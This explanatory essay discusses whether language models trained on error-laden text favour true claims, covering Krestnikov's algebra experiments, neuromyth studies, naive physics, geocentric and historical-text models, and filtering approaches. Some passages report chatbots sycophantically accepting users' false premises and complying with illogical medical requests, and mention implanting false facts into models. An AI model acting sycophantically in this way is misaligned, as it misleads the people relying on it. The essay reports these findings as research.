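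Even 0.001% of a collection of 100 billion tokens is a million tokens, which is at the low end of the range in which Slocum's models began to accept a false fact. Under frequency matching, a model's answer also depends on how much of the text about the same question is false, rather than on the false text's share of the whole collection. If a collection contained 4 million tokens about a treatment, all of them accurate, adding a million tokens of misinformation about it would make a fifth of the text on that treatment false.

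## A corrected measure and a smaller effect, November 2026

Early versions of Krestnikov's paper reported that models trained on random errors strongly preferred the correct answers. In November 2026, Krestnikov published a fourth version with a different measure, and most of this apparent preference disappeared. The early results relied on pair accuracy, which is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one sampled wrong solution. When every problem came with one correct and one randomly wrong solution, pair accuracy rose from 65% in the smallest models to 85% in the largest.

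Pair accuracy is flawed because scattered errors split their probability. In the earlier example with ten equally common wrong answers, a model that only matched frequencies gave the true answer the higher probability in every pair. The null for pair accuracy is then 100%, so a score of 85% is no evidence of a preference for true claims. The same happens with just two equally likely wrong answers, since each gets only 25% and the true answer gets 50%.

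With one false rule there is nothing to split, so the null is 50%. The early comparison of about 85% for random errors with about 50% for systematic ones therefore used scores with different nulls.

Researchers had met a similar problem in multiple-choice tests. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) asked which country in North America has the most people. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one, because most of the probability for the right country went to its more usual names. They corrected for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a short neutral prompt, which raised the largest GPT-3 model's score on one commonsense test from 61.0% to 66.7%. Splitting probability among different wordings lowered the probability of the correct answer in their tests, whereas in Krestnikov's corpora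 it lowers the probability of the wrong ones.

### Adding up the wrong answers

The corrected measure adds up the wrong answers before comparing them with the correct one. Write P(c) for the probability of the correct answer and F for the false family, meaning all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced for the problem. Then

family share = P(c) ÷ [P(c) + Σ P(f)],

where the sum runs over every f in F. With ten wrong answers at 5% each, this is 50 ÷ (50 + 50) = 50%, as it should be for a model with no preference.

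*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) used a similar score, dividing the total probability of a question's true reference answers by the total probability of its true and false ones. People wrote those lists by hand, so they couldn't include every false answer. A program generates Krestnikov's errors, so it is possible to list the whole family. A script checks that the wrong answer in the corpus is on the list.

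The realized share uses only the wrong answer r that the training text contains for the problem:

realized share = P(c) ÷ [P(c) + P(r)].

The measure's null value depends on how much the model has memorized. Here are the scores of three imaginary models on a problem with ten possible wrong answers, one of which appeared in training. Pair accuracy compares the correct answer with a wrong answer sampled from all ten and counts a tie as half a win.

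| What the model does | Pair accuracy | Realized share | Family share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong one | 100% | 90.9% | 50% |
| Gives 50% to the correct answer and 50% to the wrong one it saw | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses evenly among all 11 answers | 50% | 50% | 9.1% |

The first two models both match frequencies, but only the family share gives them the same score. The realized share can be high even for a model with no preference. In one of Krestnikov's experiments, two sizes of model had realized shares of 92.5% and 92.7%, on problems with 17.5 possible wrong answers on average. A frequency-matching model that couldn't predict which wrong answer a problem had received would score about 94%.

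The last row shows a weakness of the family share. A model that can't do the algebra scores far below 50%, even though it doesn't favor any wrong answer over the right one.

### Nine points instead of thirty-seven

Krestnikov applied the new measure to models trained on the corpus that has one correct and one wrong solution per problem, using four training runs at each size. The last column of the table comes from models trained on error-free text in a related experiment with 18 possible wrong answers per problem.

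| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Family share, random errors | Family share, error-free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 64.1% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 93.2% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 97.3% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 99.7% |

Only the largest models had a family share above 50%, by 9 points. Their realized share, 77.6%, was 28 points above 50%, and their pair accuracy was 37 points above. Krestnikov concludes that the older measures overstate the effect three- to fourfold.

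The two shares also give a rough idea of what the largest models had memorized. Of every 100 points of probability these models gave to the correct answer and its false family, 59 went to the correct answer. A realized share of 77.6% implies that about 17 went to the wrong answer that appeared in training, leaving 24 for wrong answers the models had never seen for that problem. The models had evidently memorized some of the individual errors and learned the general form of the rest.

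When one false rule produced the errors, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across the four sizes. Each problem has only one wrong answer in this case, so the family share and the realized share are equal.

These scores are slightly below 50%, apparently because the false answers were shorter, by 0.58 characters on average. A false rule that drops a term produces a shorter answer, and shorter answers tend to be more probable. On problems where both answers had the same length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Consistent with this explanation, the smallest models' pair accuracy on this kind of corpus rose from 43.5% to 49.3% when Krestnikov trained them on tokens of several characters instead of single characters.

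### What low and high scores can hide

A low score, such as the small models' family share of 18.6%, can have a cause other than a preference for falsehoods. The models trained on error-free text had seen no wrong answers, so an ideal measure would give them 100%. The largest of these scored within 0.3 points of that, but the smallest scored only 64.1%.

The shortfall comes from adding up many small probabilities. A model that is weak at algebra assigns a little probability to every plausible answer. If each of 18 wrong answers gets only 3% as much as the correct one, together they get 54% as much, and the family share falls to about 65%. Against a single wrong answer, the same small models scored 95.1%.

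This leakage can explain part of the low scores on random errors. If the smallest models had no preference and lost probability at the same rate, they would score about half of 64.1%, or 32%. They scored 18.6%, but they had also learned from text in which half of the solutions were wrong, which probably left them worse at algebra. As Krestnikov points out, a score below 50% could reflect either a preference for false answers or a lack of skill. The low scores therefore don't rule out a preference for truth in the smaller models.

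The measure becomes useless when the family is large enough. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs with names swapped for other names, and tested them on paragraphs with an average of 2,764 possible wrong names. Models trained on the unaltered paragraphs should have scored close to 100%, but scored between 1.7% and 5.6%. Models trained on random substitutions scored about as low, which is not evidence about their preferences.

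The measure could also be biased in the other direction, because the family contains only the mistakes that the program could have made, and a model can make others. Suppose a model assigns 50% probability to the correct answer, 35% to the family, and 15% to wrong answers outside the family. Its family share is 50 ÷ 85, or about 59%, which is what the largest models scored. The models trained on error-free data can't be used to test for this bias, because they had no errors to imitate imperfectly.

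The 59.0% figure means that the correct answer is more probable than all the listed wrong answers combined, which is a weaker result than its probability exceeding its frequency in the text. But if imprecise imitation were the whole explanation, the excess should shrink as larger models learn the form of the errors better, and in the other experiments it mostly did not shrink.

### One solution per problem, and more errors per problem

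In a second corpus, which Krestnikov calls the standard one, each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. Random errors could take about 5.5 forms per problem, so the sum included fewer small probabilities. The family share was 50.2% in the smallest models, 57.6% at 12 million parameters, 59.0% at 26 million and 59.4% at 86 million. With one false rule, the share stayed between 47.3% and 50.1%.

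Answer length explains little of this difference. When Krestnikov kept only problems whose correct and wrong answers were equally long, the largest models scored 58.5% when trained on random errors and 49.7% when trained on one false rule. The effect appeared in two corpora at 86 million parameters, and in the standard corpus it was already present at 12 million. It grew by less than two points between 12 million parameters and the largest size, so the steady rise in the early pair-accuracy results mostly had other causes.

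Krestnikov also raised the number of random errors per correct solution from one to two and four, with two runs of the largest model at each new ratio. With K errors per correct solution, the null is 1/(K + 1). The family shares below are for problems with answers of equal length, while pair accuracy is for all problems.

| Errors per correct solution | Null for family share | Family share | Excess over null | Pair accuracy |
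|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 57.3% | 7.3 points | 88.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 40.9% | 7.6 points | 79.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 31.4% | 11.4 points | 76.3% |

As errors became more common, pair accuracy fell, but the excess over the null grew from 6.3 points to 16.1 over all problems, including those with answers of different lengths. The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that noise weakened the preference. Imprecise imitation could also contribute to the growth in the excess, since more of the text consists of errors to imitate as errors become more common. With four errors per correct solution, the models still gave more than two thirds of the probability to wrong answers.

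### What the models wrote

Pair accuracy and the two shares are all calculated from answers the models did not write. Krestnikov also had the models attempt 500 problems, always choosing the most probable next character, and checked the solutions with a computer algebra program. The largest models solved 52.8% after training on random errors and 35.6% after training on one false rule. The smallest solved 30.5% and 20.8%, respectively.

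The difference varied by type of problem at the largest size:

| Type of problem | Trained on random errors | Trained on one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | 79.5% | 56.5% |
| Factoring | 70.4% | 38.3% |
| Solving equations | 61.0% | 45.7% |

The models trained on random errors solved none of the multi-step arithmetic problems.

This is the most practical of the results, but it can be explained without a preference for truth. Zhang et al. and Abreu et al. had already shown that always choosing the most probable output removes scattered errors. With one false rule, a model that matches frequencies would give the true and false answers equal probability and be wrong about half the time. The factoring results are close to that, since the success rate fell by almost half.

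### Larger models and new problems

The family shares in the main experiment came from problems the models had trained on. Krestnikov then tested whether the effect carries over to new problems, using larger models and a corpus of 500,000 texts. Training covered less than half a pass through the corpus, and Krestnikov kept about 2,500 problems for testing. Each problem had about 17.5 possible wrong answers. The null was between 50.0% and 51.3% because a few arithmetic errors look the same.

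Some of the models had the same general design as OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and others the newer Qwen3 design from the Chinese company Alibaba. Krestnikov trained all of them from scratch. These are their family shares on problems with answers of equal length:

| Design and parameters | Random errors | One false rule | Error-free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 86 million | 45.5% | 52.4% | 91.0% |
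| GPT-2, 202 million | 48.5% | 51.9% | 92.2% |
| GPT-2, 413 million | 51.2% | 50.5% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3, 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3, 474 million | 54.9% | 49.9% | 97.2% |

Only the Qwen3 models trained on random errors scored clearly above the null. The 86-million-parameter models showed no sign of the effect that the main experiment had found at that size. They scored 45.5%, exactly what a model with no preference and the leakage in the last column would score (half of 91.0%).

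The comparison at about 415 million parameters is useful because the two models are almost the same size. The model with the GPT-2 design scored 52.3% in one run and 50.1% in another, which Krestnikov calls inconclusive. It also leaked more probability after error-free training, about as much as the GPT-2 model half its size. The same rough correction puts its null near 47%, so it may have a small preference for true claims, but two runs aren't enough to tell.

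The effect also appeared in Qwen3 models with 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters, again after less than half a pass through the text. Leakage was small at these sizes, with scores between 96.4% and 99.0% after error-free training.

Matching answers by length changes the result substantially. At 474 million parameters, the family share for random errors was 54.9% on problems with answers of equal length but 49.6% over all problems. Matching is reasonable because length affects an answer's probability whether or not the answer is true. But it means the evidence for an effect on new problems comes from a selected part of the test.

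### Which claims survived

Krestnikov withdrew the claim that adding a second false rule restores the preference for truth. In the early results, pair accuracy in the smallest models had risen from 47% with one false rule to 78% with two and 88% with ten. The probability of the correct answer relative to all the false ones combined was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. Pair accuracy had risen because adding rules split the wrong answers' probability among more answers. Leakage may explain some of the decline after two rules, since these were the smallest models, but the new scores don't support the original claim.

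That claim was one of the three predictions from the compression argument. A broader claim, that the preference grows steadily as errors become harder to compress, also failed. Krestnikov had compared how well an ordinary file compressor shrinks the correct and incorrect solutions. Across nine kinds of corpus, a larger difference went with higher pair accuracy. When Krestnikov replaced pair accuracy with the corrected measure for the five corpora with one to ten false rules, the relationship ran in the opposite direction, though five points are too few to establish a reversal. Krestnikov now offers compression as an interpretation.

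Several other early results remain in the paper but no longer count as evidence of a preference. On Wikipedia paragraphs with randomly substituted names, pair accuracy was about 70%, whereas frequency matching alone would give nearly 100%. Pair accuracy also stayed above 50% when only one solution in ten was correct, but scattered errors can produce that result without any preference. Krestnikov has only pair accuracy for a 490-million-parameter model trained mostly on ordinary web text, so there is still no controlled evidence of the effect in ordinary text.

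Almost all the results for a single false rule held under the corrected measure, because such a rule gives only one wrong answer, so probability isn't split among several. The models showed no clear preference for truth over an equally common false rule, and they followed the false rule when it was more common. With four false solutions for every correct one, the smallest models preferred the false answer in about 90% of pairs. The contrast with random errors also held, though it was smaller, at 86 million parameters and in the larger Qwen3 models.

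In another set of experiments, however, where correct and false answers were almost equal in length, a single false rule left the family share above 50% at every size, including 55.6% at 86 million parameters. That 5.6-point excess is more than half of the nine points that Krestnikov found with random errors in the main experiment. A model can therefore favor correct answers by several points even when the errors all follow one rule, so the randomness of the errors may not account for all nine points.

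## What this implies for misconceptions that many people share

If a few hundred people multiply 47 by 86 in their heads, those who get it wrong will give dozens of different answers, but many of those who are wrong about how much of the brain people use will say 10%. A shared misconception resembles the single false rule in Krestnikov's corpora because people state it in much the same form. Its probability therefore isn't split among alternatives, and always choosing the most probable answer doesn't remove it.

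An early sign of this came in 2021, when Lin and colleagues used TruthfulQA and found that the larger models of the time repeated common falsehoods more often than the smaller ones. In the algebra experiments, small models preferred a false rule's answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed that rule.

In one version of the Wikipedia experiment, Krestnikov replaced names in the paragraphs using one fixed list, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models trained on a mixture that was half true and half altered. On new paragraphs, they assigned the true version a higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they showed no preference for the truth. The altered paragraphs were about 28 characters longer on average, and Krestnikov couldn't correct for this because hardly any pairs matched in length. Still, the result matches the one from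 algebra.

### Five questions to ask of a misconception

Real misconceptions differ from an invented rule, and from each other, in ways that should affect what a model learns.

The relevant comparison is how often the misconception and its correction appear in text that bears on the same question. A text that merely calls a claim false may not count as a correction. Mayne and colleagues found that models still treated claims as true despite such warnings, and that stating the true fact worked better. Some errors get few corrections of any kind. After a journal retracts a paper, the paper and the articles that cited it remain available as training data. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answers confidently without accounting for later revisions or retractions.

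Wrong answers to a question may vary or repeat the same mistake. Wrong guesses at the distance to the Sun vary widely, but people who are wrong about the seasons often say that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer.

A shared misconception may be an isolated false fact, which answers only one question, or it may follow from a false rule. A model that has learned a false rule will make predictable mistakes on new problems, because the rule also gives answers to questions that nobody has written about.

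How firmly a model learns a shared misconception may depend on how much else in the training text the misconception contradicts. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, implanted falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge about the world stayed brittle. But a contradiction may have little effect unless the text brings the conflicting claims together. When Krestnikov added chained verification steps to a variant of the algebra corpus, pair accuracy under a false rule rose. This result is only a hint, because there is no family share for that variant.

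Do recognizable sources carry it? If careful writers repeat it too, a model can't confine it to one kind of text.

Here is how three familiar misconceptions compare. The entries are judgments, not counts from a training corpus.

| | People use 10% of their brains | A moving object needs a continuing force | The Sun goes around the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency against the correction | Common, but so are articles that debunk it | Seldom stated as a theory, often implied in everyday descriptions | Rare in modern text, except in histories of astronomy |
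| False forms | One | Disputed | One main form |
| Generated by a rule | No | Yes, by one rule or several | Yes |
| Contradicts other text | Neuroscience, but little that most people write about | Mechanics, but not everyday experience | Nearly all modern astronomy, but little medieval science |
| Recognizable sources | Only partly, since teachers repeat it as well | No | Yes, mostly old books |

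### The 10% myth and other current tests

The brain myth has a single form, which should help it survive. But it is also famous as a myth, so a model's training data will include many texts in which people ask whether it is true and answer that it isn't. This suggests a model is likely to reject the claim when asked about it directly, but be less reliable when the claim is only a background assumption.

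In 2025, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues tested both situations with ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for their paper *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*. Neuromyths are false beliefs about the brain and learning. The researchers asked each chatbot whether statements from earlier surveys, including the 10% claim, were correct. They then rewrote the statements as requests a teacher might make. In one, the teacher assumes that students use only 10% of their brains and asks for exercises to unlock the other 90%. A chatbot passed if it gave any hint that the assumption was wrong.

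*Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?* (Moeller and Spitzer, 2025) reports that chatbots identified neuromyths better than people did when asked about them directly. One example is the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. Doing better than people here is a modest achievement, since teachers in most surveys accept 40% to 60% of neuromyths. The chatbots also often failed to correct the same myths when a teacher's request assumed they were true.

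The chatbots flagged the myths much more often when Richter and colleagues added an instruction to correct unsupported assumptions, so the models evidently had the knowledge to object. An instruction to rely on scientific evidence made little difference.

The gap has two plausible explanations. One is that ordinary text that starts from a false assumption usually continues with it, so a model that predicts text well should do the same. Ravfogel's models behaved this way when they gave correct answers a lower probability after false statements. Richter and colleagues favor the other explanation, sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with the user. Developers can strengthen this tendency by rewarding answers that people like. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it tested only finished chatbots. Giving the same requests to a model before and after its training as an assistant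 would help separate them.

Similarly, in medicine, Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports that models such as GPT-4 consistently complied with illogical requests that would produce false medical information, although they had the knowledge to identify the requests as illogical. Those models are now old, and the finding concerns how they respond to requests more than which claims they judge to be true.

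*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports a less favorable result for language models on direct questions. The researchers gave 28 statements about autism, 18 of them myths, to 178 people in Spain and to May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. The reported error rates were 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models.

These totals are hard to trust because the paper's figures for how people answered each statement imply an average error rate of about 24%. The totals may differ because they measure agreement with all the statements, true and false together. Someone who answered everything correctly would then score 36%, because 10 of the 28 statements are true.

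In the same data, the models did relatively well on claims that many articles debunk, such as that screen use causes autism. They did worse on claims about people's inner and social lives, such as that autistic people have no empathy or that repetitive behaviors serve no purpose. This fits the idea that the number of explicit corrections matters. The researchers suggest instead that people learn the truth about these claims from knowing someone with autism, and about a fifth of their participants had a close relationship with an autistic person. Both explanations could be true, since people rarely write down what those around them can already see.

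We can't tell from any of these results how pretraining handles a shared misconception. Krestnikov did test pretraining, but with small models, mostly formal mathematics and fixed proportions of errors. On the web, those proportions are unknown and vary by topic, and a correction often looks different from the error. It may be longer or more recent, or appear on a fact-checking site, and it usually repeats the myth before rejecting it. Krestnikov therefore makes no claims about commercial models.

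Developers also train chatbots further after pretraining, which can hide the effects of pretraining. A pretrained model might give half of its probability to a myth, and a few thousand examples of good answers might then teach it to reject that myth whenever someone asks. The chatbot's correct answer would not be evidence that predicting text favors the truth. A chatbot that goes along with a myth may also have learned to do so from this later training.

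### Is naive physics a theory or a set of fragments?

Many people believe that a moving object needs a force to keep it moving. According to Newton's first law, a moving object with no net force on it continues at the same speed in a straight line. A hockey puck slows down because friction acts on it, not because the push from the stick has run out.

In the early 1980s the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that people's wrong answers about motion come from a fairly consistent theory. He proposed that people think setting an object in motion gives it an internal force, or impetus, which keeps it going and gradually fades. Medieval philosophers held a similar theory. In one of McCloskey's problems, a person walking at a steady pace drops a ball. The ball keeps its forward motion and lands beside the walker, but about half of the students said it would fall straight down. Somewhat fewer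 gave the right answer, and only a few said it would move backward.

Nearly all the mistaken students made the same mistake, so the most common answer was false. A model trained on all the students' answers would be in the situation described at the start of this section.

Andrea diSessa, a researcher in science education, thought such answers were less systematic than McCloskey claimed. He argued that people have many small intuitions drawn from experience, such as that more effort produces more motion, or that motion dies away by itself. Each is useful in some situations, as when a heavy box on a carpet stops once you stop pushing it. People make mistakes when a situation prompts an intuition that doesn't apply to it. A student might correctly explain the flight of a ball thrown into the air by gravity alone, but then say, when asked about the top of its flight, that an upward force there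 exactly balances gravity.

The dispute continued for decades. In 2002, Christos Ioannides and Stella Vosniadou reported that about nine in ten of the Greek children they interviewed used one of a few consistent meanings of "force". In 2004, diSessa and colleagues reported much less consistency among American students asked similar questions.

If McCloskey is right, the text people write about motion should contain something close to a single false rule. The algebra experiments then suggest that a model will prefer whichever rule appears more often in its training data, whether or not it is true. A model that learned the false rule would also apply it to new situations, such as a ball thrown inside a moving train, and its mistakes there would be consistent with one another.

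If diSessa is right, the outcome depends on whether different people use the same intuition for the same question, which interviews with individual children don't measure. A child who uses different intuitions for different questions is inconsistent, but if most children use the same intuition for the same question, their wrong answers still agree. A model learns from the answers of many people, and their mistakes would be scattered only if they had different intuitions about the same situation.

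An experiment by Krestnikov is a rough analogy. Each algebra problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and the corpora differed mainly in how a program chose which one to print. In one corpus, the program chose at random. In another, it made one of ten fixed errors, depending on the last digit of a number in the problem. These wrong answers looked varied, but anyone who found the pattern could predict them from the question, much as one might predict a student's intuition from the situation.

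These are the family shares on new problems for models with 474 million parameters, where a model with no preference would score about 50%:

| How the program chose the wrong answer | Family share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By one false rule | 49.9% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| By the last digits of two numbers, added | 49.2% |
| By the last digits of three numbers, added | 48.8% |

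The correct answers lost their advantage when the models could learn which error to expect. The first three kinds of corpus ranked in the same order in models with up to 3 billion parameters. In the third row, the correct answer was still almost twice as probable as the wrong answer that fit the pattern, so the low score there doesn't show that the models preferred the false answers. Much of the remaining probability went to other wrong answers, so the models may just have been less sure of the arithmetic.

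A set of fragments could therefore mislead a model as easily as a single theory could, if one can predict from the question which fragment people will use. But the two views predict different behavior. If people hold a single theory, a model should give consistent wrong answers however the problem is worded, and learning the correct physics of thrown balls should also improve its answers about dropped ones. If they hold fragments, small changes in wording could switch the model between right and wrong answers, and correcting one mistake would not correct the others.

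One could test this on a pretrained model with sets of problems that share the same physics but differ in setting and wording. The results would also depend on the training text. Textbooks repeatedly state Newton's laws, but few people write down a theory of impetus. Belief in impetus appears mostly in phrases such as a ball "running out of force", so a model may learn to give the right answer to textbook problems and the naive answer in stories.

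### Geocentrism and the voice of old books

A reader of Kelly's essay raised Ptolemy's geocentric astronomy as an objection. It was a detailed system that predicted the positions of the planets and fitted the physics of its time. But it contradicts almost everything else in today's text, from the theory of gravity to reports of space missions, so a modern model has good reason to treat it as a belief recorded in old books.

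De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, trained the model Qwen2.5-7B further on more of those books, including Ptolemy's *Almagest*, Aristotle's *On the Heavens* and a medieval textbook by Sacrobosco. A filter removed passages that mentioned Copernicus or the Earth's motion, including translators' notes. De Bernardis then had the model continue sentences written in an old-fashioned style, such as one about why planets sometimes seem to move backward. Another language model classified 560 continuations from each version by whether they put the Earth or the Sun at the center and whether they used premodern explanations, such as celestial spheres.

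| | Original model | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premodern explanation | 31–35% | 64.5% | 65.4% |
| Geocentric | 8.2% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| Heliocentric | 21.4% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Geocentric, among premodern explanations | 24.3% | 22.7% | 23.5% |

(The paper gives two different figures for premodern explanations in the original model.)

Geocentric answers almost doubled, but they remained about a quarter of the premodern explanations. De Bernardis concludes that the training mainly made the model write like an old book more often, and barely changed what it claimed when it did. This fits the idea that a model associates a falsehood with a type of source.

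The training did change some of the content, though. Among premodern explanations, the share in which the Earth moves fell from 12.7% to 2.2%, and vague answers mostly took their place. The prompts also imitated old books, so we can't tell from the experiment what the model would say to someone who simply asked whether the Earth moves.

De Bernardis also trained a model with 110 million parameters from scratch. It was trained first on 2,851 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, with astronomy filtered out, and then on the old astronomical texts. The share of geocentric continuations fell from 3.3% to 1.9% after the astronomy training, though one might expect it to rise, while the share of ambiguous ones rose from 41% to 55%. The model had picked up the cautious phrasing of medieval scholars, such as "it would seem". About 94% of its output was only partly coherent, so it was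 probably too weak to have learned any astronomical theory.

A model can also assert old beliefs because someone asks it to play a historical figure. Sturgeon, Africa and Black studied this in Llama 3.3 70B, using ten figures such as Aristotle and Darwin and five typical characters from past eras (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 2026). For each, they collected 120 false statements that the person would have believed. One of Darwin's was that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether. They applied a probe to the model's internal activity to measure how true the model represented each statement to be, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

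| Training for the role | Rise in probe score | Defended the belief when challenged | Used it in related reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions answered in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |

After the lighter training, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the probe's scores for the old beliefs barely changed. The longer training, which also had the model write about itself in character, changed the scores more and made the model much more likely to stand by those beliefs. So a model can usually learn a character's beliefs without representing them as true, but this separation weakens as training on the character gets deeper. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probe might measure something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

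### Models that have read only old text

A modern model that imitates Aristotle has also been trained on Newton's physics, so a cleaner test would use a model whose training data doesn't contain the correction. Several groups have now trained models from scratch on historical text, mainly to study the past or to see whether a model can anticipate later discoveries.

Talkie is the largest of the models that Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared in *A Language Model from 1913*. According to *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. Luo and colleagues' own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of that text comes from books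 in Harvard's library.

Both models seem to reflect the period of their training text. The developers measured how many bits each model needs to encode short descriptions of historical events, and found that it needs more for events after its training text ends. Talkie also produces opinions that suit 1930. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* includes output that describes a second world war as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", along with a warning about animosities in Europe.

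That single forecast doesn't show whether such a model holds the scientific theories of its time. The developers' tests cover events, language, arithmetic and general knowledge, but don't compare a period's false theories with their rivals.

Weak models would make such a comparison difficult. On hard multiple-choice questions from school science, TypewriterLM got 27.9% right and talkie got 35.6%, while guessing would get about 25%. If TypewriterLM gave an outdated answer about light, it might have learned the aether theory or might be bad at physics. For events before their cutoffs, the versions trained for conversation gave the correct year and some further correct detail 6.2% of the time (TypewriterLM) and 34.5% of the time (talkie).

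Levine and colleagues provide a useful control, a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and the same amount of computation but trained on web text. Talkie does worse than its twin on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closes about half of the gap. The rest may come from poor scans and differences in what the old texts are about. In the developers' experiments, models learned from machine-read pages only 30% as efficiently as from pages that people had transcribed, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

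Later knowledge also leaks into the training data. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a later volume of a publication that had begun before 1913. Their models recalled less than 1% of later events, but even a small leak matters when testing whether a model could reject a theory without having been trained on the refutation. Talkie's conversational training adds another risk because it involved two modern Claude models, so the version without that training would be better to test.

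Even a perfect historical model would reflect what people published and what libraries kept. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people interact with either the historical model talkie or a modern model. They note that such conversations don't establish what people of the period believed.

Published text is what matters, though, for testing whether models favor the truth. By 1913, physicists had written both for and against the aether. One could count how often the texts in TypewriterLM's corpus support each side, then measure the probability that the model assigns to each. If the model favored the side later shown to be right more than the counts imply, that would be evidence that models can favor the truth when trained on real text about a shared error. Geocentrism wouldn't work for this test, because English books printed after 1700 mostly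 assumed that the Earth moves, and De Bernardis could find too little earlier text to train even a small model on it alone.

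## Ways to keep shared errors out of what a model believes

Developers could try to remove shared misconceptions from the training text. There is far too much web text for people to check by hand, so developers would need an automatic way to find the false claims.

### Filters that look for disagreement

One kind of filter compares documents that answer the same question and discards answers that few of them give. Suppose that experts are each right 40% of the time, as in the earlier example, and that the filter discards any answer found in fewer than 20% of the documents. If the errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each appears in 6% of the documents, so the filter removes all ten and leaves only the correct answer. If everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, that answer appears in 60% of the documents and the filter removes nothing. A stricter filter that kept only the most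 common answer would then remove the correct one.

Krestnikov likewise warns that coordinated errors would get past filters based on diversity. These filters work best on scattered errors, which a model tends to leave out anyway when it always chooses the most probable answer. Because they look for disagreement, they also can't detect a misconception that no author in the collection disputes.

Removing duplicates helps when hundreds of websites carry the same article, but not when hundreds of people have learned the same false claim and write it in their own words.

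### Connecting a false rule to something checkable

Another approach is to leave the errors in the text and add material that conflicts with them. Suppose a document uses the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 5. A checking step could then substitute x = 1 into both expressions, which gives 17 for the original and 7 for the answer. The document will then contain either a visible mismatch or a second mistake that hides it. A model that has learned only the false rule can't predict the 17.

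Krestnikov tried something similar, taking a corpus with systematic errors and adding verification steps that drew on other areas of mathematics. The table shows pair accuracy with and without these steps.

| Parameters | With verification steps | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 70.9% | 47.2% |
| 12 million | 64.2% | 49.6% |
| 86 million | 60.5% | 51.4% |

The gain falls from about 24 points to 9 as the models grow, but Krestnikov advises against concluding that larger models cope better with a contradictory rule. In the experiments with random errors, pair accuracy exceeded the family share by 53 points in the smallest models and by 28 in the largest, so the measure alone could produce a decline.

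In a second experiment, again with the smallest models, Krestnikov mixed correct problems from other domains into a corpus with systematic errors. When these problems made up a quarter of the mixture, pair accuracy on differentiation rose from 35% to 56%, so the models went from preferring the false answers to slightly preferring the correct ones. Accuracy fell when the added problems made up half, possibly because less of the text was about differentiation.

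Krestnikov didn't repeat either experiment with the family share. This matters most for the verification steps, because a failed check might take several forms, and pair accuracy could then rise only because the false solutions split their probability.

If the effect is real, it should help more with some misconceptions than with others. Belief in impetus implies that a ball dropped by a walker falls straight down, so a text can state that prediction and then report where the ball landed. The 10% myth predicts little that people can check without a laboratory. Timing may also matter. Slocum and colleagues implanted a falsehood in models and then confronted them with contradictory facts, and the models mostly kept the falsehood, whereas Krestnikov's checks were in the training text from the start.

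### Recording who said what

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose changing what the model learns to predict. Their project, Scientist AI, is the main research program of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. It aims mainly at AI without hidden goals, but its design is also relevant to shared errors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the idea as learning from human text by explaining it instead of imitating it.

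The first step is to sort the training data into factual observations and communication acts. Factual observations are direct measurements, outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. Nearly everything else is recorded as a communication act, in the form "author A wrote X", with its date and place of publication. This includes scientific theories, so the system doesn't have to accept the current consensus.

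A neural network called the predictor then learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. A second component, the Explainer, suggests unobserved statements that could account for a record. If the record is that someone claimed X, the Explainer must suggest "X is true", but it can also suggest other causes, such as the person's motives or the culture they grew up in.

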